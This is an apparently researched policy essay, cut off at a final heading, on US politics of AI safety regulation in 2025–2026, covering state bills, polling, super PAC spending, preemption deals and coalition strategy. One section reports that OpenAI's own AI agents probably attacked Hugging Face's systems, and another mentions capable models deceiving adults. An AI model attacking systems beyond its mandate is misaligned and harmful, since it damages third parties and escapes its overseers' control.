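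The argument against obscurity is that it favours the companies the rules are meant to restrain. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those closer to what leading developers already did became law. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suggested that a large company might welcome such a law because it can avoid new compliance costs while its competitors have to match its existing practices. SB 53 still isn't a case of capture, because the public gains something when a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. Companies also don't always get the weakest version of a law. In Illinois, SB 315 kept its mandatory audit even though the bill never became as famous as SB 1047.

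SB 53's content differed so much from SB 1047's that its success can't be credited to obscurity. Attention also depends partly on content, since a bill with a shutdown requirement and large penalties gives people more to fight about. The RAISE Act attracted less national attention than SB 1047, but it too lost its strictest provisions before Governor Hochul signed it. This is weak evidence that strict duties are hard to pass even with less publicity. The comparison is imperfect because by December 2025 Hochul had SB 53 to copy and the Trump administration was threatening states over their AI laws.

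The evidence that obscure rules lack public defenders is better. Cruz's revised moratorium would have spared state laws on children's safety but not those on frontier safety, and the FRONTIER Act makes much the same distinction, partly because it would replace the state frontier laws with similar federal duties. Some state legislators and specialist groups did object. But a member of Congress who votes to override a child-safety law has to explain the vote to parents, whereas hardly any voters will ask about a safety framework.

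## How AI safety rules become a public and partisan issue

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Probably few of those voters could have described a frontier safety law, and Republicans and Democrats didn't necessarily disagree about one. An issue becomes public when more people pay attention to it, and partisan when the parties take opposite sides. These changes often happen together, but either can happen without the other.

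| Public attention | Parties mostly agreed | Parties divided |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Idaho's 2019 law on software that assesses defendants before trial, which passed unanimously | Colorado's 2021 law on algorithms in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote |
| High | The Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 | The health insurance law of 2010, which passed without a Republican vote |

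Pollsters measure attention to an issue by asking people how much it matters to them. Division is the gap between the parties' answers or votes on the issue. If 85 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans want developers to report safety incidents, the issue isn't partisan, however much it matters to them.

### What divided state legislators before ChatGPT

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied American states between 2019 and 2022. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part. They also traced how four AI measures became law.

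The legislators agreed more about the risks of AI than about what to do about them. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and there was no clear difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
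| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of automating jobs outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted responded, and those who did are probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators, and there were only about 43 Democrats. With groups this small, a gap between the parties usually has to reach 15 to 20 percentage points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences over police and military use are larger than that, but the apparent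 agreement about ethical risks could hide a moderate disagreement.

In the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues examined four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy subsystem the issue belongs to. A policy subsystem is the legislators, officials, groups and experts who regularly handle one subject, such as education or policing.

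Idaho's law shows how much a bill's prospects can depend on how its supporters define the problem. They first presented the bill as a defence against racial bias, and it would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that such bias existed. Representative Chaney, the Republican sponsor, then argued mainly that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the proof requirement, and a bill that opened the software's documents to public inspection passed unanimously.

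In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later legislators went beyond notice and consent and considered making some employers report the race of applicants and of those they hired. A Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended this as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it. A Democrat had meanwhile complained that notice alone might do little about discrimination and give employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of bipartisan agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may support a notice rule because they hope to avoid further regulation, while Democrats may support it because they expect more to follow.

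The two Colorado cases differed in who testified. In 2021 ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill on insurance pricing or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year legislators considered pausing purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported the pause. Only a trade association and one developer, Clearview AI, testified against it, and Republicans split over it.

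Business sometimes pushes Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, a trade association of bail insurers helped draft the bill because software that increased pretrial releases threatened its members' income.

### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when people frame a new issue so that it falls into the policy subsystem most favourable to their aims. It resembles venue shopping, in which people take a dispute to the court, committee or agency most likely to agree with them. A subsystem shopper may stay in the same committee but change what its members think the issue is about, and therefore which experts and interest groups they listen to.

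The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it look less like another argument about crime. When Idaho legislators were considering a bill about bail, a civil liberties lobbyist told them about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit interested members who had been sceptical, and the bill came to be about the government's use of software in general.

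The case studies can't show which trigger mattered most, because the two Colorado bills differed in their problem, tool, witnesses and subsystem. They also differed in who would bear the cost, since the insurance law put duties on private companies and the facial recognition law mostly restrained public bodies. Wilson's theory could therefore explain the difference in votes without any of the four triggers.

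The study also covers only measures that passed, so it can't show how often party conflict kills a bill. Its period ends in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. All four measures regulated how people use AI, and none put duties on the developers of the most capable models. Jacobson and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as developers coordinated their lobbying more and legislators moved on to stronger tools, and both changes had happened by 2026.

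### The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it. OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack on 26 August. Politicians who wanted to regulate frontier developers could now cite an attack that had harmed a real company, rather than a prediction.

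The responses did not follow party lines. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for external evaluators inside the laboratories and for coordination on how fast to proceed. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with much of it, and laboratory employees also called for a deliberate pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and President Trump rejected guardrails.

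The attack's effect is easy to overstate. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. NDTV Profit links the public's growing unease over the year to both a series of AI-enabled hacks and the backlash against data centres. To separate the effect of the hacks from that of the backlash, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after July.

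On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

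The accord could make AI safety less partisan, because a Republican president has now publicly accepted that frontier developers need internal controls and outside checks. A Republican legislator who wants to require audits can present them as the president's idea. But the accord also gives Republicans a reason to vote against such a law, since the companies have already promised to do part of what it would require. This resembles the agreement over notice in Illinois.

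### What voters told pollsters

Pollsters asked about AI in several ways in the second half of 2026.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic survey, August | Do you oppose data centres in your community? | 65% opposed |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much did AI and data centres count in your vote? | More than half said heavily |
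| NBC exit poll, November | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds said harm |
| CBS exit poll, November | Do you oppose data centres in your community? | Large majorities opposed |

The questions are paraphrased from news reports, and small differences in wording matter. Lau and colleagues describe the NBC exit poll question about voting as covering "AI and data centers", while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says it covered "AI data centers". With either wording, someone angry about a new power line, someone afraid of losing a job and someone worried about human extinction could all give the same answer, so the question can't show how many voters care about the safety of frontier models.

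The 3 per cent in October and the majority in November are compatible, because a person can name only one most important issue but can have many reasons for a vote. By the stricter measure, which is closer to Culpepper's definition of salience, AI still mattered much less than the cost of living. But the two concerns overlap. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres is that they raise electricity prices.

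The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Its designers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed general distrust of AI and the industry. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before any large deployment, the closest these polls come to frontier safety.

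The same survey found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed local data centres, a 24-point gap but a majority in both parties. No comparable figures are available for frontier safety duties. Jacobson and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that found no significant association between party and how important people thought AI governance was. They also cite more recent research that found growing partisan divides.

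### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats on 3 November, and gained six governorships. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Voters also restricted data centres in nearly all of about 40 ballot measures.

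In the August survey, 48 per cent of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Much of this gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. The researchers still found a link between opposition and vote choice after they accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But a single survey can't show whether the opinion or the choice of candidate came first. Some people may have chosen a Democrat because they disliked data centres, while others may have picked up the opinion from a candidate they already liked.

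Larger issues also hurt Republicans. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes an electorate unhappy about prices and its own finances. Most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was wrong.

Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited by Reason. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to run such ads. If Reason is right, data centres were drawing a lot of attention while becoming a less partisan issue, at least among candidates. The main exception was Trump, who continued to praise them.

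### The money on each side

Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending in the campaign. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic |
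| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit, and other estimates are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Part of the difference probably comes from spending outside those races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

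The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The victory also weakened donors' support for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it.

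After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. His sources thought the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's own reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, was that money is more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI.

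The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans had expected to hold. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also lists four Republican Senate candidates who lost despite support from the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

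Public First did better with Democrats. It helped Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, win House seats. The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group of workers and activists, spent more than $1 million against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, both of whom lost.

### Why wins don't prove influence

The gap between Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent and Public First's 59 per cent depends heavily on which races each network chose. If a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nobody's vote. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which builds goodwill with future legislators and makes the committee look powerful.

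Losses are also hard to interpret. Graham might have lost by more without the money. In a year when voters turned sharply against Republicans, a committee backing Republicans in close races would have lost many of them whatever it said about AI. Candidates with AI or crypto money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, by White's count, but that result mostly reflects crypto money. Crypto committees spent over $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

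A candidate who wins with a committee's help may not do what it wants. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, backed state AI regulation that the committee's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails.

Money can also influence legislators without deciding an election. They may avoid a subject because they fear becoming the next target, or take a donor's call when a bill is in committee. This favours whoever wants to stop a law, since a bill can fail at so many points in Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks legislators now fear voters more than the industry's money.

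Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither set out to make AI a party issue. But Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, so Public First's new allies in Congress are probably mostly Democrats. Its spending could add to a partisan divide that it was trying to avoid.

### A Republican bill against a Republican White House

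Utah is one of the clearest cases of a fight within one party over frontier safety. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, the state representative who criticized the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Its compute threshold, revenue test, safety plans and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents were much the same as those in California's SB 53. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

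The bill also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that children were likely to use. Whether or not Fiefia intended it, this clause worked as subsystem shopping by giving legislators who knew nothing about frontier models a familiar reason to support the bill.

A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast. He will join the Senate in January.

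The primary result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on frontier AI and still win easily four months later. It doesn't show that Republican voters wanted the bill, because without a poll of the district nobody can tell how many of them had heard of it. The bill's failure is stronger evidence about the party's officials. The House committee's vote suggests that Utah Republicans had no settled objection to safety duties before the president's staff raised one.

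### Are the parties sorting?

Children's safety is still the part of AI policy where the parties agree most. Hawley is working with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on strict age limits and criminal penalties for companies whose AI products have sexual interactions with minors. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor that the subject was "the one place" with strong bipartisan agreement. Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, described children's safety as the lens through which many people see AI.

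In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and one Republican as chairs and more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised. The caucus is only weak evidence against partisan sorting, because it can't send a bill to the floor and joining requires little commitment. The House has also had a bipartisan AI caucus since 2017, throughout the period when votes on AI became more partisan.

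The new Democratic majorities give both parties reasons to take sides. Many Democrats won on platforms critical of the industry and will want visible results. They also plan to investigate the administration's decisions on Nvidia's chips, and Republicans may come to see AI oversight as one more way to attack Trump. Lori Trahan may go ahead with her redrafted FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author.

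Democratic leaders also have to decide which committees will handle AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A special panel could develop its own experts and ways of working. If AI stays with the existing committees, each is likely to treat it as part of an older argument about energy, consumer protection or law enforcement, and some of those arguments are already very partisan.

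So far the parties seem to be dividing more over who should regulate AI and how strictly than over whether it is dangerous. State legislators divided in much the same way in 2021. A vote in the Senate would reveal more than one in the House, where Democrats can pass a bill without any Republicans. Democrats need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Hawley's position on children's safety doesn't guarantee that he would vote for audits of frontier developers.

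## Arguments for and against linking safety to other causes

Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats can't get frontier safety rules through the Senate without some Republicans, and advocates of such rules disagree about how to win the votes. Some would give the industry preemption in return. Others would ally with parents' groups, unions, artists, churches and opponents of data centres, who can bring more voters. Still others would leave the subject to specialists.

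### A narrow deal with the industry

In autumn 2025 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, proposed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that Congress pass limited safety rules for frontier models and preempt a wider range of state AI laws in return. Leicht thinks the supporters of safety rules and their opponents in the industry are both "on borrowed time". He expects politicians to respond to lost jobs and harm to children as AI affects more people, and neither concern leads naturally to rules for frontier models. A union that can get a law on layoffs has little reason to push for tests of whether models can help make bioweapons. He therefore wants both camps to settle before other groups take over the debate.

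Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, suggested a deal that would write the main duties of California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought this offered safety advocates too little, since they already had SB 53. He wanted the deal to add at least light testing before release, or basic rules for developers as companies. In return, safety advocates would have to keep clauses about current harms out of the bill, because every extra duty would make the deal less attractive to the industry.

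The main objection is that the other groups in the coalition would lose state laws that each of them cares about, which they protected by helping to defeat the moratorium of 2025. Suppose a safety group values a federal frontier rule at 5 and the state laws it would lose at 2, while its allies would lose 4. The deal would leave the safety group 3 better off. If it waits, it keeps the state laws and has a chance *p* of getting the federal rule later, an expected gain of 5*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is above 60 per cent. Leicht thinks *p* is falling, while many other advocates think it is rising. Whatever *p* is, the allies would lose 4 under the deal and may not help the safety group again.

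Leicht admits that safety groups would damage their relationships with allies, but argues that a united coalition can block bad laws without winning rules for frontier AI, and that Congress could address some of the allies' concerns in separate bills. He also suggests that groups with close allies could express "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they won't fight the deal. This part of the plan is hard to defend, since allies who found out would have good reason to distrust the group's next public statement.

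A weak federal rule could also last a long time. *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warns that weak standards would "effectively function as a moratorium" on stronger state laws. Leicht expects Congress to return later to the subjects a deal leaves out, but that doesn't help if the frontier rule itself is too weak. Congress would have to overcome the usual obstacles to amend it, and meanwhile the states could do nothing. Congress could make the preemption expire after a few years and keep the safety duties permanent, though the industry would probably offer less for a temporary benefit.

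### When Congress might act

Early the next year, Leicht (2026) predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that there would be deadlock until the midterm elections, then a short period in which Congress could pass a law, then deadlock again once presidential primary campaigns began in late 2027. Before the midterms, Democrats could expect better terms by waiting. Afterwards, he told ChinaTalk in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, members of both parties "can't go into another election cycle having done nothing about this". During the primaries, candidates who wanted to campaign on AI would have a reason to stop anyone from settling the issue.

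The first prediction came true, as Congress passed no such law before the election. Leicht also rightly expected Alex Bores to lose his primary. But part of his case for an early deal looks weaker now. He argued that safety advocates could not offset the industry's political money, but Public First's own figures suggest it outspent Leading the Future. He also thought waiting would weaken safety advocates, but after the election Lori Trahan changed her bill so that stronger state laws would survive. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists frontier safety among the Democrats' likely priorities.

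So advocates who refused a deal in 2025 seem to have a better bargaining position a year later, though they still have no federal law. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht had warned against assuming that a better position would produce a law. He argued that a weaker industry can't easily get preemption, but that this doesn't give Congress a reason to choose a frontier rule over the many more popular AI laws it could pass. A deal may also require bigger concessions now. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so there will probably be more state laws for allies to defend and for the industry to want to preempt.

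### A coalition with parents' groups

Supporters of a broad coalition think concern about children can produce rules that also help against frontier risks. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90 per cent of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of the industry's growth. Danny Weiss, of the campaign group Common Sense Media, compares chatbots to car seats, which have to pass tests before children use them. He says concern about children has "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when people had been talking only about beating China.

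His group supported AB 1064, a California bill that would originally have required safety audits of AI products. The legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

The table compares measures that Transformer discusses with two from a longer list in Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. The last column is a judgement about how much each measure would help with frontier risks.

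| Measure | What it could do for children | Use against frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm | High, if the law also requires tests for weapons or loss of control |
| Outside audits | Check whether safeguards for minors work | High, if auditors also examine security |
| Publishing safety practices | Let parents compare products | Moderate, since outsiders could see which tests a developer skipped |
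| Safety by design | Reduce flattery and manipulation | Moderate, since more capable models may also deceive adults |
| Age checks | Keep minors off some services | Almost none |
| A ban on chatbots for minors | Prevent some harmful conversations | Almost none |
| Limits on collecting data for training | Protect privacy | Little |

A test for self-harm advice doesn't measure bioweapons risk, but once a law gives independent testers access to a model before release, legislators can add a second test more easily than they could create the whole system. Common Sense Media has started its own testing laboratory, and Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* sums up the approach as "Don't trust — verify". Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation helped to launch the laboratory, so it will have to show that it can criticize their products.

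Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal transparency and audit rules for frontier developers that cover risks to children along with other risks. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, said that adults are equally vulnerable to manipulation, so they would benefit from safer design too.

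In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht also sees child safety as an opportunity, but he fears that legislators will waste it on age checks. He argues that these have failed on other online services because children lie about their age, hide their location or move to less careful sites. If a child gets round the checks and comes to harm, the developer can say that its system worked and blame the parents. Meanwhile the public thinks that Congress has dealt with the problem. "Whack-a-mole solutions gradually strip political salience from important issues", he writes. He would rather use the pressure to set rules on how persuasive AI systems treat any user, and have licensed private bodies check whether developers meet them.

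### Workers, artists and opponents of data centres

Some groups already combine these causes. Public First Action, which is behind the Public First network, asks candidates about children, jobs, whistleblowers and national security in one questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that backed several losing Senate candidates, began in March 2026 as a coalition concerned with children and workers (Macias, 2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*). William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, won a House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres and calling for a pause in AI development.

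Leicht doubts that such alliances will produce frontier rules. Suppose a popular bill on jobs also contains a clause on frontier testing. The industry may not be able to stop the bill, but it can offer to drop its opposition if the sponsors remove the clause. The unions would then have to choose between securing the law they want and keeping a clause that safety groups wanted. He also fears that popular groups will start to avoid safety organizations if those organizations seem to attract the industry's money to the other side.

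His doubts about how much partners will sacrifice may be too strong. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, although the bill included no protections for actors on copyright or digital replicas. But signing a letter of support is a much smaller sacrifice for a union than risking its own bill.

Leicht later said that isolated frontier policy rarely succeeds, and that advocates should link each part of it to something the public already cares about. This advice is compatible with his earlier position, even though it resembles the case for a coalition, because he had been warning against clauses that opponents can easily remove. If a law protected children by requiring tests for deception and flattery, for example, opponents could not remove the tests without also removing the protection that children's groups wanted.

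Congress can also override one part of a state law that combines AI safety with another cause and leave the rest in force. If Utah had enacted HB 286, the July version of the FRONTIER Act could have overridden the Utah law's frontier AI duties but left its child protection plan in force, judging by Broadband Breakfast's account of the two bills.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People who care about different risks can sometimes want the same rule. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend that researchers worried about present harms and future catastrophes look for such rules together. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges may agree on a ruling without agreeing on the theory behind it. They think such agreements, which in their view include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, suit problems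 that need urgent action when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

When two groups support the same policy, their agreement doesn't depend on promises, as a vote trade does. If both want independent audits, both get what they want once the law passes.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two groups could work together: norms for publishing risky research, limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection of political autonomy. On publication, for example, one group may worry about criminals misusing a model and the other about the open release of much more powerful systems later. Stix and Maas expect that joint proposals would confuse the public less and carry more weight with policymakers. Rules that don't depend on a particular forecast of AI progress could also last longer.

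Supporters of linking safety to other causes draw on the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers argued publicly about whether tiny self-copying machines were possible, which may have reduced their political influence. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975, by contrast, agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. But the organizers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The meeting therefore shows that specialists can agree quickly on a narrow question, but it is weaker evidence that people with very different concerns can agree.

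Stix and Maas identify several weaknesses in their own proposal. The parties may not know when their agreement will break down, because they never discussed how far it went. A quick agreement can also cut short a debate that might have led to a better policy. Their most practical warning is that groups may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, that commits nobody to anything. For example, a civil rights group and a biosecurity expert may both support outside audits until legislators have to decide whether auditors will check if AI systems discriminate, if they help people make viruses, or both.

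In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders, several leading computer scientists and a priest who advises the Vatican signed it. The proposal is more specific than a call for responsible AI, but it leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how a government would enforce the ban. The signatories may disagree over those details once somebody drafts them.

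### Leaving safety to specialists

Supporters of an expert-led approach argue that frontier safety is too technical and changes too fast to be handled in a bill that must also meet other groups' demands. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that the young science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Officials can also act without a coalition when the evidence alarms them. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute in June 2025. Less than a year later, it assigned the same institute to review new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. But the administration changed its mind quickly, and it could do so again.

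Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to avoid binding rules. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways software makers reduce the burden of a law. They can design a product so that the law doesn't apply, or they can influence the law itself. Yew and Judge classify model evaluations as a way of influencing the law.

Developers promise to add certain safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability. According to Yew and Judge, developers present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises but too new to support a law. Governments then fund better tests and cooperate with the developers, which makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy and a binding law look less urgent. Yew and Judge also note that Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish what it finds or whether the developer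 acted on it.

They don't claim that safety techniques fail, and they accept that regulators need technical experts. Their evidence is mostly companies' own statements, which show that companies make the argument but not how much it has weakened any law. A test can be good enough for a company to use internally and still be a poor basis for fines, so the argument isn't necessarily a pretext. California's SB 53 also complicates their account, because it made the voluntary safety frameworks they criticize legally binding.

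AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes the related charge that the government had let industry-centred experts lead its approach to AI. It adds that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, even though the bill covered very few models. This suggests that companies welcome expert-led safety work mainly while it stays voluntary. Safety advocates and the industry are therefore less aligned than critics sometimes imply.

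### Does attention to one risk crowd out another?

Part of the disagreement over coalitions comes from a belief that people can worry about only so much. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, asked readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Leicht has the opposite worry, that present harms will push frontier risks out of the debate.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits,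 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed more in content than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently drop.

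| Rating of immediate harms after existential-risk headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear after adjustment |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear after adjustment | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after adjustment | +0.11, no clear effect |

The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested, since some would seem true by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction theory, and it did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

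Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but they can't settle what happens in a legislature. A participant can rate two risks higher at once, while a committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one to add another. Money and expert staff are also limited. Legislators listen to organized groups and party leaders, who may react very differently from the average person in a survey. They also see years of news coverage, whereas the experiments measured opinions right after a single exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and divide funding.

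Their article doesn't test Leicht's worry either. A researcher could check whether present harms crowd out frontier risks in Congress by counting the hearings and staff assigned to each subject before and after an event such as a child's death. The copyright dispute that helped delay Britain's AI bill may be an example of such crowding out.

### Will partners stay after a partial win?

Opponents of a coalition can often give one partner what it wants without conceding anything on frontier safety, as the White House tried to do in its talks with Senator Blackburn. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect electricity customers from costs related to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. If it passes, some people now angry about data centres may lose interest in AI.

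Some partial rules could make AI less safe, though a partial win is still worth having if it protects people. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the second company can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all. One plausible reason is that the first company can do less safety work if it knows the law will force the second to make up for it. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance. The model isn't based on data, so it shows only that this could happen. Still, it gives safety advocates a reason to object if a coalition settles for rules that cover chatbot companies but not the developers whose models they use.

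### Does linkage make safety more partisan?

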